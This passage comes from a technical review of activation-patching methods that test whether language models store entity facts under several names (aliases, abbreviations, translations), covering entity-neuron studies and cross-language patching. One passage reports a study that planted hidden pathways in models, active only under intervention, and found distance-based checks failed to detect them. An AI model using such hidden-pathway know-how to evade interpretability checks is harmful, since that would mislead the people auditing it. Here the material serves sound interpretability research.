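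A simpler check is to copy a state back into the place it came from, which should change nothing. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) includes this check in an experiment that transfers a subject word's states from a trained copy of a model into the original. The answer margins did not change at all, so the copying itself did not alter the results.

### Facts known under only one name

Experimenters usually exclude facts that the model doesn't know, since a patch can't transfer them. Yona and colleagues replaced each entity's name with "X" and activated the entity's cell there. They counted only the 109 of 262 questions for which Qwen2.5-7B had the right answer among its top five tokens when the name was in place. By the same standard, activating the entity's cell recovered 63.3% of these answers, compared with 1.8% for another entity's cell.

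With an alias, the experimenter has to decide whether the model must give a fact under both names or only under the main one. If the experiment includes only facts that the model gives under both names, all of them could be stored twice, once under each name, so a successful patch is weak evidence against token-keyed lookup. If it includes every fact that the model gives under the main name, some patches will fail only because the model doesn't link the alias to the entity.

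Keeping both groups and analysing them separately is probably best. A prompt such as "Edson Arantes do Nascimento is better known as" can help show whether the model connects the birth name with "Pelé". If the model completes the prompt with "Pelé" but can't name his clubs when given the birth name, that is evidence of separate storage, since a shared state would have made the clubs available too.

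When a model gives a fact under both names, a wrong answer can be more informative than a correct one. If it gives the wrong year for Pelé's first World Cup, a shared state should produce the same wrong year when the question uses his birth name. Separate entries, learned from different texts, would be less likely to contain the same error. Experimenters can also average the states of several names, as Dumas and colleagues did across languages, or teach the model a new fact under one name and ask for it under another. Teaching a new fact addresses the duplication problem most directly, because the experimenter controls which name the fact was taught under.

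### Layer, position and shared tokens

A patch at layer 0 only swaps the word, so copying just the last token of a longer name there inserts only a fragment of the name. Copying all the tokens will seem to work perfectly, but only because the model then reads the new name as usual. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, recorded how hidden states change when one entity's name replaces another, and added that change to the hidden states for a different question. At the input, this fully reproduced the effect of typing the new name, by construction. Halfway through the network, it reproduced 46–70% of the effect, depending on the model.

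The word itself can still account for most of the effect a few layers later. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) copied states that help a model retrieve facts it has learned. At layer 4 of Pythia-410M, copying such a state gave 96% accuracy, but a state from text without any entity still gave 73%, so most of the effect came from the final token. At layer 6, the entity-free state gave only 2%, while states that carried an entity gave 70–78%. This suggests a useful control for alias experiments, which is to copy a state with the same last token from text that doesn't refer to an entity.

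The useful range lies between these lowest layers and the late ones, where patching the subject state no longer has much effect. This range may differ between names, since the model could need more layers to interpret a long, rare name than to interpret "Pelé". A comparison at one fixed layer would then miss an alias that reaches the same state at a later layer. Experimenters should therefore try several layers, and perhaps copy a state from a higher layer of the source prompt into a lower layer of the target.

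The experimenter can also replace the state in one layer only, or in that layer and all later ones. If only one layer is replaced, later layers at that position can still attend to "Roger" and bring back some information about Federer. Dumas and colleagues overwrote every later layer as well, because information about the concept seemed to reach the end of the prompt over several layers. This keeps the old name out of that position, but it also copies in whatever the source run computed there in the later layers. If the replacement works when it starts at layer 5, that doesn't show that the information was already present at layer 5.

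Patching several layers together can also exaggerate an effect. Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, together and one at a time. The peak effect from joint patching was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects, depending on the number of layers. They suggest starting with single layers and patching several together only if the single-layer effects are small.

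A patch can cover one token or the whole name. Patching one token is the stricter test, because a single vector has to carry everything about the entity, but it will miss names whose decisive token comes before the patched one. Patching every token copies more information, including much of the spelling in early layers. It also requires the two names to have the same number of tokens, which "Roger Federer" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" probably don't. Wang and Xu avoid this requirement by copying the last-token state to every position of the target's name, whereas Cárdenas Piepereit fills the target prompt with the word "thing" until the lengths match.

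The choice of which tokens to patch had a large effect in the experiment with object descriptions. Halfway through each of the three models, patching all the description's tokens favoured the right name over the closely related donor. Patching only the last prompt token had no significant advantage over that donor. Cárdenas Piepereit notes that copying all the tokens comes close to transplanting the description itself.

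Many aliases share tokens with the main name, as "Obama" does with "Barack Obama", so a lookup on the shared token could explain a successful patch. Pairs without common tokens, such as "Pelé" and his birth name, "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", are much better evidence. When tokens overlap, the experimenter needs a donor that shares the tokens but refers to a different entity, as "Milton Nascimento" shares the ending of Pelé's birth name. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron in Yona and colleagues' list, which shows that token overlap is a real concern.

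### States the model does not normally produce

A patched model can end up in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain how this happens when a patch replaces only part of a vector. Suppose that all natural states lie within a disc of radius $r$. Two of them, measured from the centre, are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. A patch that combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives

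$$\hat h = (r, r), \qquad \lVert \hat h \rVert = \sqrt{2}\,r,$$

which lies outside the disc. This matters for any attempt to copy only the part of the state that two names share. Copying a whole state avoids this problem, but the combination of Pelé's state with the surrounding tokens of "Roger Federer" is still unusual.

Grant and colleagues point out that such a divergence is often harmless, because the unusual part may not affect later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on real text, and this pathway may happen to produce the expected answer. The experimenter would then see a successful patch and draw the wrong conclusion about how the model normally works.

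Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easy such cases are to detect. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts and could only become active under an intervention. One safeguard is to measure the distance between the patched state and the nearest natural states. On a task about "he" and "she", this distance was worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. Those patched states were, if anything, closer to natural ones.

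In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, at about 30% for one grammar task. Liu and Chen got that result with an optimised search for directions to change, which they deliberately kept away from the directions that normally carry the answer. None of their tasks involved facts about entities, but the results suggest that simply copying an alias's state is fairly safe and that patches using an optimised direction need more checking.

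### Information that is present and information that is used

Comparing the states for two names is much easier than patching them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. But the states for any two people may be quite similar, because both are names and appear at the same point in an English sentence. A similarity of 0.9 between "Pelé" and his birth name is little evidence of a shared state if "Pelé" and "Maradona" also have a similarity of 0.9.

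A linear probe can also mislead. If it is trained on both names, it can learn from the labels to assign both states to Pelé even if they have nothing in common, just as a single neuron's key can match two unrelated vectors. To avoid this, the experimenter can train the probe on one name and test it on the other. If it still identifies Pelé, the two states have something in common.

Even then, the result only shows that the information can be decoded from the state, not that the model uses it, because later layers may still answer from the part of the state that is specific to the name. Dumas and colleagues likewise treat similarity, probing and early projections onto the vocabulary as useful descriptions but not as causal evidence.

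Different ways of reading a state can also disagree, so a poor read-out doesn't mean that the information is missing. Cárdenas Piepereit found that in middle layers the state after a description was much closer to the right name's state than to those of most comparison names. When the same state was inserted into a separate prompt designed to make the model reveal its content, the right name ranked close to chance. But patching all the description's states into a naming prompt clearly favoured the right name.

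Patching gives more direct evidence of whether the model uses a state, because the experimenter changes the state and observes the answer. But a successful alias patch shows only that later layers can use the state in the target prompt. To find out whether they rely on it in ordinary text, the experimenter should also replace the alias's own state in "Edson Arantes do Nascimento was born in" with one from a prompt about another person. If the model then no longer gives the right answer, it was probably using the original state.

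### When a patch changes nothing

If an alias patch has no effect, the two names may lead to different states. But the patch may instead be at the wrong layer, the model may not have an early site at the last subject token, or the model may be unable to produce the fact when given the alias.

The answer could also depend on two states together. For example, later layers might need both the last token of a long name and an earlier one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* compares this to an AND gate, where restoring one input has no effect while the other is still wrong. In the opposite experiment, the experimenter replaces the alias's own state with another and looks for a loss. If a second route can also supply the answer, as in an OR gate, no loss appears. Some models have backup components that become active after such a disruption, and in one case they made up for about 70%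 of the lost effect.

The experiment may also be too small. Chen and colleagues compared 31 to 35 groups of questions in most of their tests. They calculate that they would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it went in the predicted direction in about 71 to 80% of groups. They caution that failing to detect an effect does not show that two conditions are equivalent.

A failed alias patch is informative only if the model gives the fact when the alias itself is in the target prompt, and if a patch from the usual name works at the same position and layer. If both conditions hold but the alias patch fails across all the useful layers, with enough examples to detect a moderate effect, it is hard to argue that the two names share a subject state. This would not confirm token-keyed lookup, because an entry that contains the fact in a form later layers can read should also have worked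 in the patch. The model may instead keep the information at an earlier token of the alias, or in a form that only works together with the rest of that name.

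## Aliases, abbreviations and misspellings

Researchers have compared the neurons that two names activate, measured how close the states for different names are, and tried to read names back out of those states. No one appears to have published a test of the full alias patch, with a patch from the usual name for comparison. The most detailed evidence comes from Yona and colleagues' search for entity cells. They tested whether single neurons affect the answer and then varied the name.

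### Finding an entity cell

To find the cell for Donald Trump, Yona and colleagues used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded the activation $a$ of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they also measured each neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over 399 generic prompts. They then put all activations on one scale:

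$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The stability score rewards neurons that are both strongly and consistently active across the prompts about one entity:

$$S = \frac{\bar z^{\,2}}{s_z + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the mean of the neuron's $z$ values over those prompts, and $s_z$ is their standard deviation. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell. For example, a neuron with $z$ values of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A neuron with values of 4 and 20 has a higher mean, 12, but scores only 18 because its standard deviation is 8.

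Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and they acknowledge that this can make results for single entities unstable. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.01 would score about 1,800, far more than either neuron above, only because its two values happen to be close. Qwen2.5-7B has over half a million MLP neurons, so some will probably score high by chance.

Neurons that came top by accident can't explain the overall pattern, though. The 200 entities come from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata, and consist of 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films. For 198 of them (99%), the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28, whereas accidental winners would have been spread over all the layers. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words.

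The prompts vary the attribute but always use the same name, so a neuron that matches the string "Donald Trump" would score as well as one that represents the man under any name. Only prompts that use other names for him can distinguish the two.

### Suppressing and activating the cell

Yona and colleagues first tested whether the cells matter for recall. They multiplied a cell's activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. When the factor for Obama's cell (neuron 10941 in layer 2) reached −3, the score for recall of facts about Obama had fallen from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump had fallen only to 0.996. In tests of this kind, suppressing 131 of the 200 cells substantially reduced recall for the cell's entity without disrupting the model in general.

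A negative factor makes the neuron write the reverse of its usual vector, at up to three times the usual strength, rather than just switching it off. This could also cancel information about Obama written by other neurons. The result is good evidence that recall depends on the direction this neuron writes in, but weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron itself.

The second test activates a cell where there is no name. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", Yona and colleagues replaced the state at "X" with an average over many entities and then set the activation of one cell to

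$$m + \alpha\,(v - m),$$

where $m$ is the cell's activation for the average entity and $v$ is its activation when the real name is present. On the 109 questions that the model could already answer from the name, the right cell recovered 63.3% of the answers, while the average state alone did no better than another entity's cell, at 1.8%. One neuron was nearly always as good as five: 41 of 79 entities passed with one and 42 with five.

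At $\alpha = 1$, the cell is as active as the real name would make it. Yona and colleagues tried nine values up to 200 and kept the best one for each entity. They note that this may make the result optimistic. At the highest values, the state must be far from anything that ordinary text produces. The control with another entity's cell makes it unlikely that any strong intervention would produce the same result, but the test doesn't establish that a cell's normal activity is enough to produce it.

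These tests make the question about names more important. If activating one neuron gives the model access to facts about Obama, another name that activates the same neuron strongly enough should probably do so too.

### The same cell under other names

To test other names, Yona and colleagues kept the prompts, changed the name and ranked all the neurons again. They report three case studies in Qwen2.5-7B. Most variant spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to neuron 10941 again. "FBI" and its full name shared neuron 11955 in layer 2, and the names of Paris in several languages shared neuron 231 in layer 1.

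The FBI example is the most informative of these for aliases. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" have no word in common, so a neuron that only matched the last token could not respond to both. Variants of "Barack Obama" are weaker evidence because many of them probably share tokens with the original.

But the FBI is an easy case, because writers often put the full name and the abbreviation side by side, which helps a model connect them. The FBI is also not among the 200 entities, so the published list has no suppression result for its neuron. Models do less well with other abbreviations. According to *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), they often give a different answer for "NYT" than for the newspaper's full name.

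Three famous entities are not enough to estimate a success rate. Yona and colleagues report a success rate for four models outside the Qwen family, measured as the share of attempts in which another form of the name led to exactly the same top neuron.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, cells that passed activation | Same top neuron under another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | Case studies only |
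| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

The last column combines spelling variants, abbreviations and translations, with ten attempts per probe. At that sample size, an observed rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%, so the differences between the four models' scores are weak evidence that the models differ.

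All four rates are far above chance, since two names would almost never lead to the same neuron by accident. But this isn't enough to show that the models recognise the entity, because the combined figure includes variants that share tokens with the usual name. A neuron that only matches those tokens would pass the test on these variants. A separate rate for names that share no tokens with the usual one would be much more useful.

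A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because two neurons with similar scores can easily swap ranks when each score depends on only two prompts, even if both neurons respond to both names. A simple control would be to repeat the search with the same name and two different prompts. If that search found the same neuron only half the time, a 50% match between different names would be as good as the method allows.

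The ranking seems fairly robust in Qwen2.5-7B. When further training turned the model into a chat assistant, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron. In the newer Qwen3-8B, variants of a name led to similar neurons, but the match was less clean.

Llama-3.1-8B has the highest match rate in the table, but only 5 of its 40 cells passed the activation test. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a neuron can respond to several forms of a name without giving the model access to the facts.

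### Different entities with the same cell

The list of cells also allows a test in the opposite direction. If a cell stands for one entity, different entities should have different cells, even when their names overlap. Yona and colleagues did not run this test, and what follows is a reading of their published table for Qwen2.5-7B. The three pairs mentioned earlier are the only ones in it that share a neuron. Here they are with four other pairs of overlapping names:

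| Names | Top neuron for each | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | Layer 2, neuron 10473 for both | Ending |
| Troy, Helen of Troy | Layer 2, neuron 17460 for both | Ending |
| Japan, Empire of Japan | Layer 1, neuron 7726 for both | Ending |
| Mexico, New Mexico | Layer 1, neuron 977; layer 4, neuron 10866 | Ending |
| New York, New York City | Layer 1, neuron 11260; layer 1, neuron 1139 | Beginning |
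| Jesus, Jesus in Islam | Layer 1, neuron 8526; layer 1, neuron 5588 | Beginning |
| Muhammad, Muhammad Ali | Layer 2, neuron 18938; layer 1, neuron 17041 | Beginning |

In four pairs on the list, one entity's whole name forms the end of the other's, and three of those pairs share a neuron. No pair that overlaps only at the beginning shares one. This pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the 200 top neurons were spread at random over the first six layers, there would be about 0.2 shared neurons on average, and no reason for them all to fall among names with the same ending.

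A lookup keyed on tokens explains this well. The state at the end of "Helen of Troy" starts as the vector for the last token of "Troy", and by layer 2 attention has had little chance to add information from "Helen". A key that mainly matches "Troy" will therefore respond to both "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", although one is a city and the other a woman.

Names that could refer to the same thing don't always have the same top neuron. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" arguably refer to one person, but they end differently and have different top neurons. The same is true of "New York" and "New York City", although "New York" may refer to the state here.

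The abstract reading is reasonable, because "Helen of Troy" mentions the city of Troy and the football club's name mentions Madrid. The neurons could represent the two cities in the abstract and respond because the longer names refer to them. This would also explain the Mexico case, since "New Mexico" contains the word but doesn't refer to the country. The token account would instead be that the neuron in this case is in layer 4, so attention has had more layers in which to combine "New" with "Mexico".

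On either reading, neuron 10473 is not specific to Atlético de Madrid. Both the club and the city passed the suppression test, so reversing this neuron impairs recall about both. The loss is specific compared with an unrelated entity, but not compared with another entity whose name has the same ending. Troy passed the test but Helen of Troy failed it, which suggests that facts about her depend more on other neurons.

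Another name for the city could help decide between the two readings. Troy is also called Ilium, which shares neither the word "Troy" nor its ending. If neuron 17460 also responded strongly to "Ilium" in a sentence about the ancient city, a match on the tokens of "Troy" could not fully explain the neuron's behavior. "Nippon" would be a similar test for Japan.

### Recognition in the first few layers

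Yona and colleagues conclude that the cells give access to an entity's identity rather than to a particular string. Their best argument is that the same neuron responds to several names, impairs recall when suppressed, and can bring back facts when activated. The shared neurons for Madrid and Troy weaken this argument but don't refute it, because a last-token match can't explain the FBI result.

The position of the cells suggests an intermediate interpretation, in which a neuron's key probably matches each of an entity's names as a separate string, as in a many-to-one lookup. Most of the cells are in the first few layers, before the middle layers, by which the subject state contains most of the model's information about the entity. A neuron in layer 2 receives a vector that has passed through only two complete layers and one further attention step, so the model has had little opportunity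 to turn "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" into a common form.

Two names can activate the same neuron and still produce different states, because many other neurons write to the same position and may differ between the names. The ranking also doesn't show whether the neuron is equally active for both. It could rank first with a $z$ of 30 for one name and 8 for the other. It would then add much less of its vector for the second name, perhaps too little to retrieve the facts.

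A useful next step would be to suppress a neuron found with one name while the prompt uses another. If suppressing the neuron found with "FBI" also stopped the model from recalling facts when the prompt says "Federal Bureau of Investigation", both names would depend on that neuron for those facts. Patching the alias's state in the middle layers would test more than a single neuron, because the copied vector would include everything the early layers had written for that name.

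### Comparing and reading out whole states

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* compares whole states for about 7,900 entities. For each entity, it averages the states at the last token of each mention, then checks whether each mention's state is closest to its own entity's average. It measures the difference between two names as the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer name. For "NYT" and "The New York Times", this is 15/18, or 0.83.

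In Llama-2 7B, the overall score for grouping an entity's names together (1 is perfect) rose from 0.3 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 8, then declined. This is consistent with names merging gradually in the early layers. But in all five models, the grouping was noticeably worse when an entity's names differed by more than 0.8 on average. The Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, scored only 0.5. Many true aliases, including "NYT" and Pelé's birth name, differ from the usual name by about this much.

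The surrounding text may also explain much of the good scores. The model read each sentence twice and the states came from the second reading, so the state for a mention of Taugrés could contain information from the rest of the sentence. The comparison also reduced the states to 20 dimensions, using the entity labels to find directions that separate the entities. This can bring together names whose states are otherwise not very similar.

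The same work also patched the model by copying the state of a mention to the position of "X" in "Does X refer to A or B?", where A and B were the right entity and a close neighbour, such as San Diego and San Francisco. With states from the best layer, Llama-2 13B chose correctly in about 74% of cases, against 50% by chance. The work doesn't report a separate figure for aliases, and when a mention was spelled like the right option, the model could have chosen correctly from the spelling alone.

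The best evidence on misspellings concerns ordinary words. Kaplan and colleagues misspelled words by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one, then checked whether the state at the last token came closest to the correctly spelled word. In Llama2-7B, it did in at least one layer for 66% of the misspelled words, compared with 93.2% of correctly spelled words that they had only split into pieces.

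Many of these random misspellings probably never appeared in the training data, so the model can't have a separate entry for each one. This is good evidence against a lookup that requires an exact match, but it is compatible with one that accepts approximate matches, because a key matches by degree and a misspelled word keeps most of its letters. An alias such as "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" doesn't resemble "Pelé" in this way.

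In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) recovered whole names from single internal states. For each layer, they trained one extra input vector that makes the model write out a name from the state at the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, although Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences. Names common in training text were easier to recover, and frequency mattered more than length.

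One example uses a nickname. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the state at "Lights" in Phi-2 produced "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11, "City of Lights" at layer 21 and "Paris" at layers 26 and 32. The model evidently connects the nickname with the city, but a single example can't show how often this happens. The main results don't show this either, because the scoring counts "New York City" as a failure when the text says "NYC". This scoring favors states that preserve the exact name used, so a low score could mean that the model had replaced an alias with the usual name.

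### The closest experiment to an alias patch

The closest published evidence comes from Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*. They collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, each matching a person's usual name with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions such as "Do [a] and [b] refer to the same person?" With English questions and both names in Latin letters, the model accepted 56.3% of the true pairs and rejected 99.6% of the false ones.

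The model seems to have more information than its answers reflect. Gopal and colleagues measured the margin, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". In a held-out test with English questions and both names in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, a true pair had a higher margin than a false one about 96% of the time. The model often distinguished true pairs from false ones but answered "yes" too rarely.

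Some of this tendency may come from spelling, because a person's two names often look alike. A simple classifier that saw only the strings scored 93.3% on the original pairs. When Gopal and colleagues chose false pairs with more similar names, the classifier's score fell to 79.6%, while a linear probe on the model's states scored 87.9% for English questions. The states therefore contain information beyond the measured similarity of the strings, but this could be familiarity with the names as well as knowledge of who the person is.

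They patched pairs that the model got wrong in Devanagari but right when one or both names were in Latin letters. In layers 10 to 18, they copied the state at one name from the Latin run into the Devanagari run. Patching the second name raised the margin by 2.66 to 3.16 on average, depending on the language of the question, while patching the first name had almost no effect.

This resembles an alias patch, but both runs use the same alias, written in different scripts. The copied state also has a different role from an ordinary subject state. The second name is the first position where the model can compare both names. When Gopal and colleagues swapped the order of the usual name and the alias, the effect stayed with the second position. Patching the attention outputs there had a much larger effect than patching the MLP outputs (5.41 against 0.51 for Marathi questions). Both findings suggest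 that the state contains the result of a comparison as well as information about the person.

The control with another person's state supports this interpretation. For Marathi questions, the right person's state raised the margin by 2.09 more than the wrong person's. The difference was 0.70 for English and −0.51 for Hindi, neither clearly different from zero. With only 12 to 24 pairs per language, these tests could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, much of the patch's effect seems to be a general shift toward "yes", which a state from a question about someone else can also produce.

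The same 601 pairs would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. Researchers could put each alias alone in a short sentence and copy its state into a question about another person's birthplace or profession. The copied state could not contain a comparison, because the source prompt would have no second name. The pairs whose spellings differ most would provide the strictest test.

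## Concepts patched between translation prompts

German "Buch" and French "livre" are different strings for one concept, just as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" are different strings for one man. Dumas and colleagues copied the states of ordinary words from one translation prompt into another, an experiment that is missing for aliases, and concluded that models represent concepts independently of language. Their results are good evidence that a model can use a state formed in one language when working in another. They are weaker evidence that the languages share a state, because separate states that lead to the same answer could produce most of the same results.

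### Patching the end of the prompt

Each prompt gives five words with their translations and then a sixth word for the model to translate. A French-to-Chinese prompt might end with "citron" and the quotation mark that opens the Chinese answer, so the next token should begin the Chinese word for "lemon". A concept can have several translations (French has "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" for a shop), so Dumas and colleagues add up the probabilities of every translation's first token. Their concepts come from a list of 200 English words for things that can be pictured.

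In the first experiment, the source prompt asks Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt asks for "lemon" from French into Chinese. The experimenters copied the state at the last token of the prompt, the opening quotation mark, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the most likely answer went through three stages:

| Patched layer | Answer | Concept from | Language from |
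|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | Target prompt | Source prompt |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | Source prompt | Source prompt |

The middle row is surprising because a state copied at layer 13 makes the model answer "limone", which neither prompt asks for. At that layer, the state seems to specify Italian as the output language but not yet contain the concept, so the model still takes the concept from the French word in the target prompt. A few layers later, the copied state contains the concept too.

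In a control, the source prompts paired random words in random languages, so there was no translation to infer. Patching in states from layers 0–11 of these prompts did not impair translation in the target prompt. In those layers, the state at the quotation mark probably only marks where an answer should go. The middle stage was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that the layers that compute the language and the concept overlap more in these models.

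Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, refine this order with whole sentences in three newer models. They took sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last-token state from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they also copied the state from a good run on a different sentence. In Gemma 3 4B, both states switched the output to English equally well at layer 16. One layer later, the state from the matching sentence began to do better, so it now carried some of the content. The other two models followed the same order:

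| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

The last column comes from pairs such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, where the patch rarely changed the language (in Gemma, at most 12% of outputs switched). Common languages in Latin script switched about as early as English. Italian probably belongs to this group, so "language first, concept second" may be truer of Italian than of languages in general. The order may also depend on the task, since Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recall facts.

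### Patching the word itself

The first experiment never produced the source concept in the target language, which would have been "book" in Chinese. It patched the state at the end of the prompt, which already contains the output language by the time it contains the concept, so the patch could not transfer the concept alone.

Dumas and colleagues therefore moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated. They cut the source prompt off after "Buch" and used the state there to replace the state at the end of "citron". The model still determined at the end of the target prompt that the answer should be in Chinese. It now gave the Chinese word for "book" a high probability when the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15.

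This is much like an alias patch, with "Buch" as the other name. It shows that the model can use a state from a German word in place of one from a French word. But the patch also overwrites every later layer at that position, which makes the range of successful layers less informative. Success from layer 0, for example, is not evidence that German and French share anything at layer 0.

Replacing the state at only one early layer wouldn't settle this either, because that is close to typing "Buch" into the French prompt.

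### Averaging over languages

Dumas and colleagues test whether a model represents concept and language independently or entangles them. A successful word patch is consistent with both hypotheses, because a model with entangled representations could still apply a German-to-Chinese procedure to the state for "Buch", if it had one.

To separate the hypotheses, they averaged the states for one concept over five source prompts and inserted the mean:

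$$h^{(\alpha)}(T) \leftarrow \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h^{(\alpha)}(S_i), \qquad \alpha = j, \dots, 31.$$

The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the prompts asked for translations into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the mean is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}.$$

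Averaging leaves the concept part unchanged but mixes the language parts. If the five language parts are equally long and orthogonal, their average is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, as long as each one, so the concept should be easier to read. If concept and language are inseparable, there is no common $z_C$ to preserve, and the mean should be a mixture that no procedure for a particular language pair can handle.

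Averaging across languages raised the probability of the right Chinese word. The same happened in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model built to be multilingual. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts that differed only in their example words did not raise the probability, so the benefit comes from combining languages.

In the main test, Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the mean came from the word that the model had to produce. Some of the gain could come from copying that word, which weakens the test somewhat.

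In a second test, the model wrote definitions instead of translations. The target prompt listed words with short definitions, and the experimenters replaced the state of the last word with another concept's mean state. The model then defined the inserted concept. The experimenters used a separate model that compares sentence meanings to score how similar these definitions were to dictionary definitions. The scores were about as high as, or higher than, those for definitions the model wrote when given the word directly, and averaging over several languages helped slightly. For the English definitions, none of the source prompts used English, so the model could not have copied an English word. Models from the Aya and Gemma families gave similar results.

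The definition test shows that the mean state is useful for more than picking a single token. It is also evidence against the model relying on a procedure that only translates between two particular languages.

### A vote among separate states

There is another way for averaging to succeed. Suppose the states $s_1, \dots, s_5$ for "book" in five languages have nothing in common, but later layers turn each of them into the same output $a$, the Chinese word. If those layers are roughly linear, then

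$$f\!\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}s_i\right) \approx \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} f(s_i) = a.$$

The model would then give the right answer without any shared concept state. Its accuracy could even improve, because if each language led to the right word 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. Five German prompts would tend to repeat the same error, so averaging over them would not help. Dumas and colleagues also compare the effect to majority voting, but they think of it as a vote among noisy copies of one concept.

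It is uncertain how linear the later layers are. In *Superposed Decoding*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) fed Llama 2 7B a weighted mixture of several token vectors and compared the result with the same mixture of the results from processing each token separately. The average cosine similarity stayed at 0.6 or more for ten generation steps, which makes a vote plausible. But *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that models given such mixtures mostly follow the most probable token and soon drop the others. Both papers mixed tokens at the input with unequal weights, whereas the translation test used equal weights and replaced the states in many layers.

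A stronger test would take something away from the state of a language that played no part in the average. The experimenter could use German, Dutch, Spanish and Russian to estimate the direction $d$ that separates "book" from other concepts, after subtracting each language's average state. The next step would be to remove that direction from the state of French "livre":

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d.$$

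Removing a "book" direction found in the other languages should make it harder for the model to translate "livre" if the languages share a representation of the concept, but should make little difference if French has a separate one. Removing the direction for a related concept, such as "newspaper", would be a useful control. Repeating the test layer by layer would show where the sharing begins, which the word patch cannot do.

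A clear loss in this test would be hard to explain as a vote. Finding no loss would be more ambiguous, because removing a direction may not remove the information. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that a linear classifier can still identify a state's language after the experimenter removes the subspace that supposedly carries it. It also warns that subspaces built from averages over languages are easy to overinterpret. The sum $z_C + z_\ell$ may be a helpful description even if the model doesn't store either part that way.

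Another narrow test would be to copy only the part of the state that carries meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, combined the weights of 80 attention heads in Llama 2 7B into one matrix that picks out word meaning. With this matrix, calculations such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" gave the right answer (here, "Beijing") 80% of the time, against 47% with the raw states. Reducing the matrix from 4,096 dimensions to 256 did not lower accuracy. If copying only this part of the state for "Buch" into "citron" gave "book" in Chinese, the rest of the German state would not be necessary to produce that answer. But the mixed state could be unlike any that normal text produces.

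### The same heads for many languages

Two studies of attention heads suggest that models mostly use the same parts of the network to translate different language pairs, which is evidence against their solving each pair separately.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied whole sentences in 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back. They started with prompts containing correct example translations and corrupted them in one of two ways. Putting the example translations into a mixture of languages removed the information about the output language. Replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language removed the hint that the answer should mean the same as the original. They then restored one attention head at a time to see which heads repaired each kind of damage.

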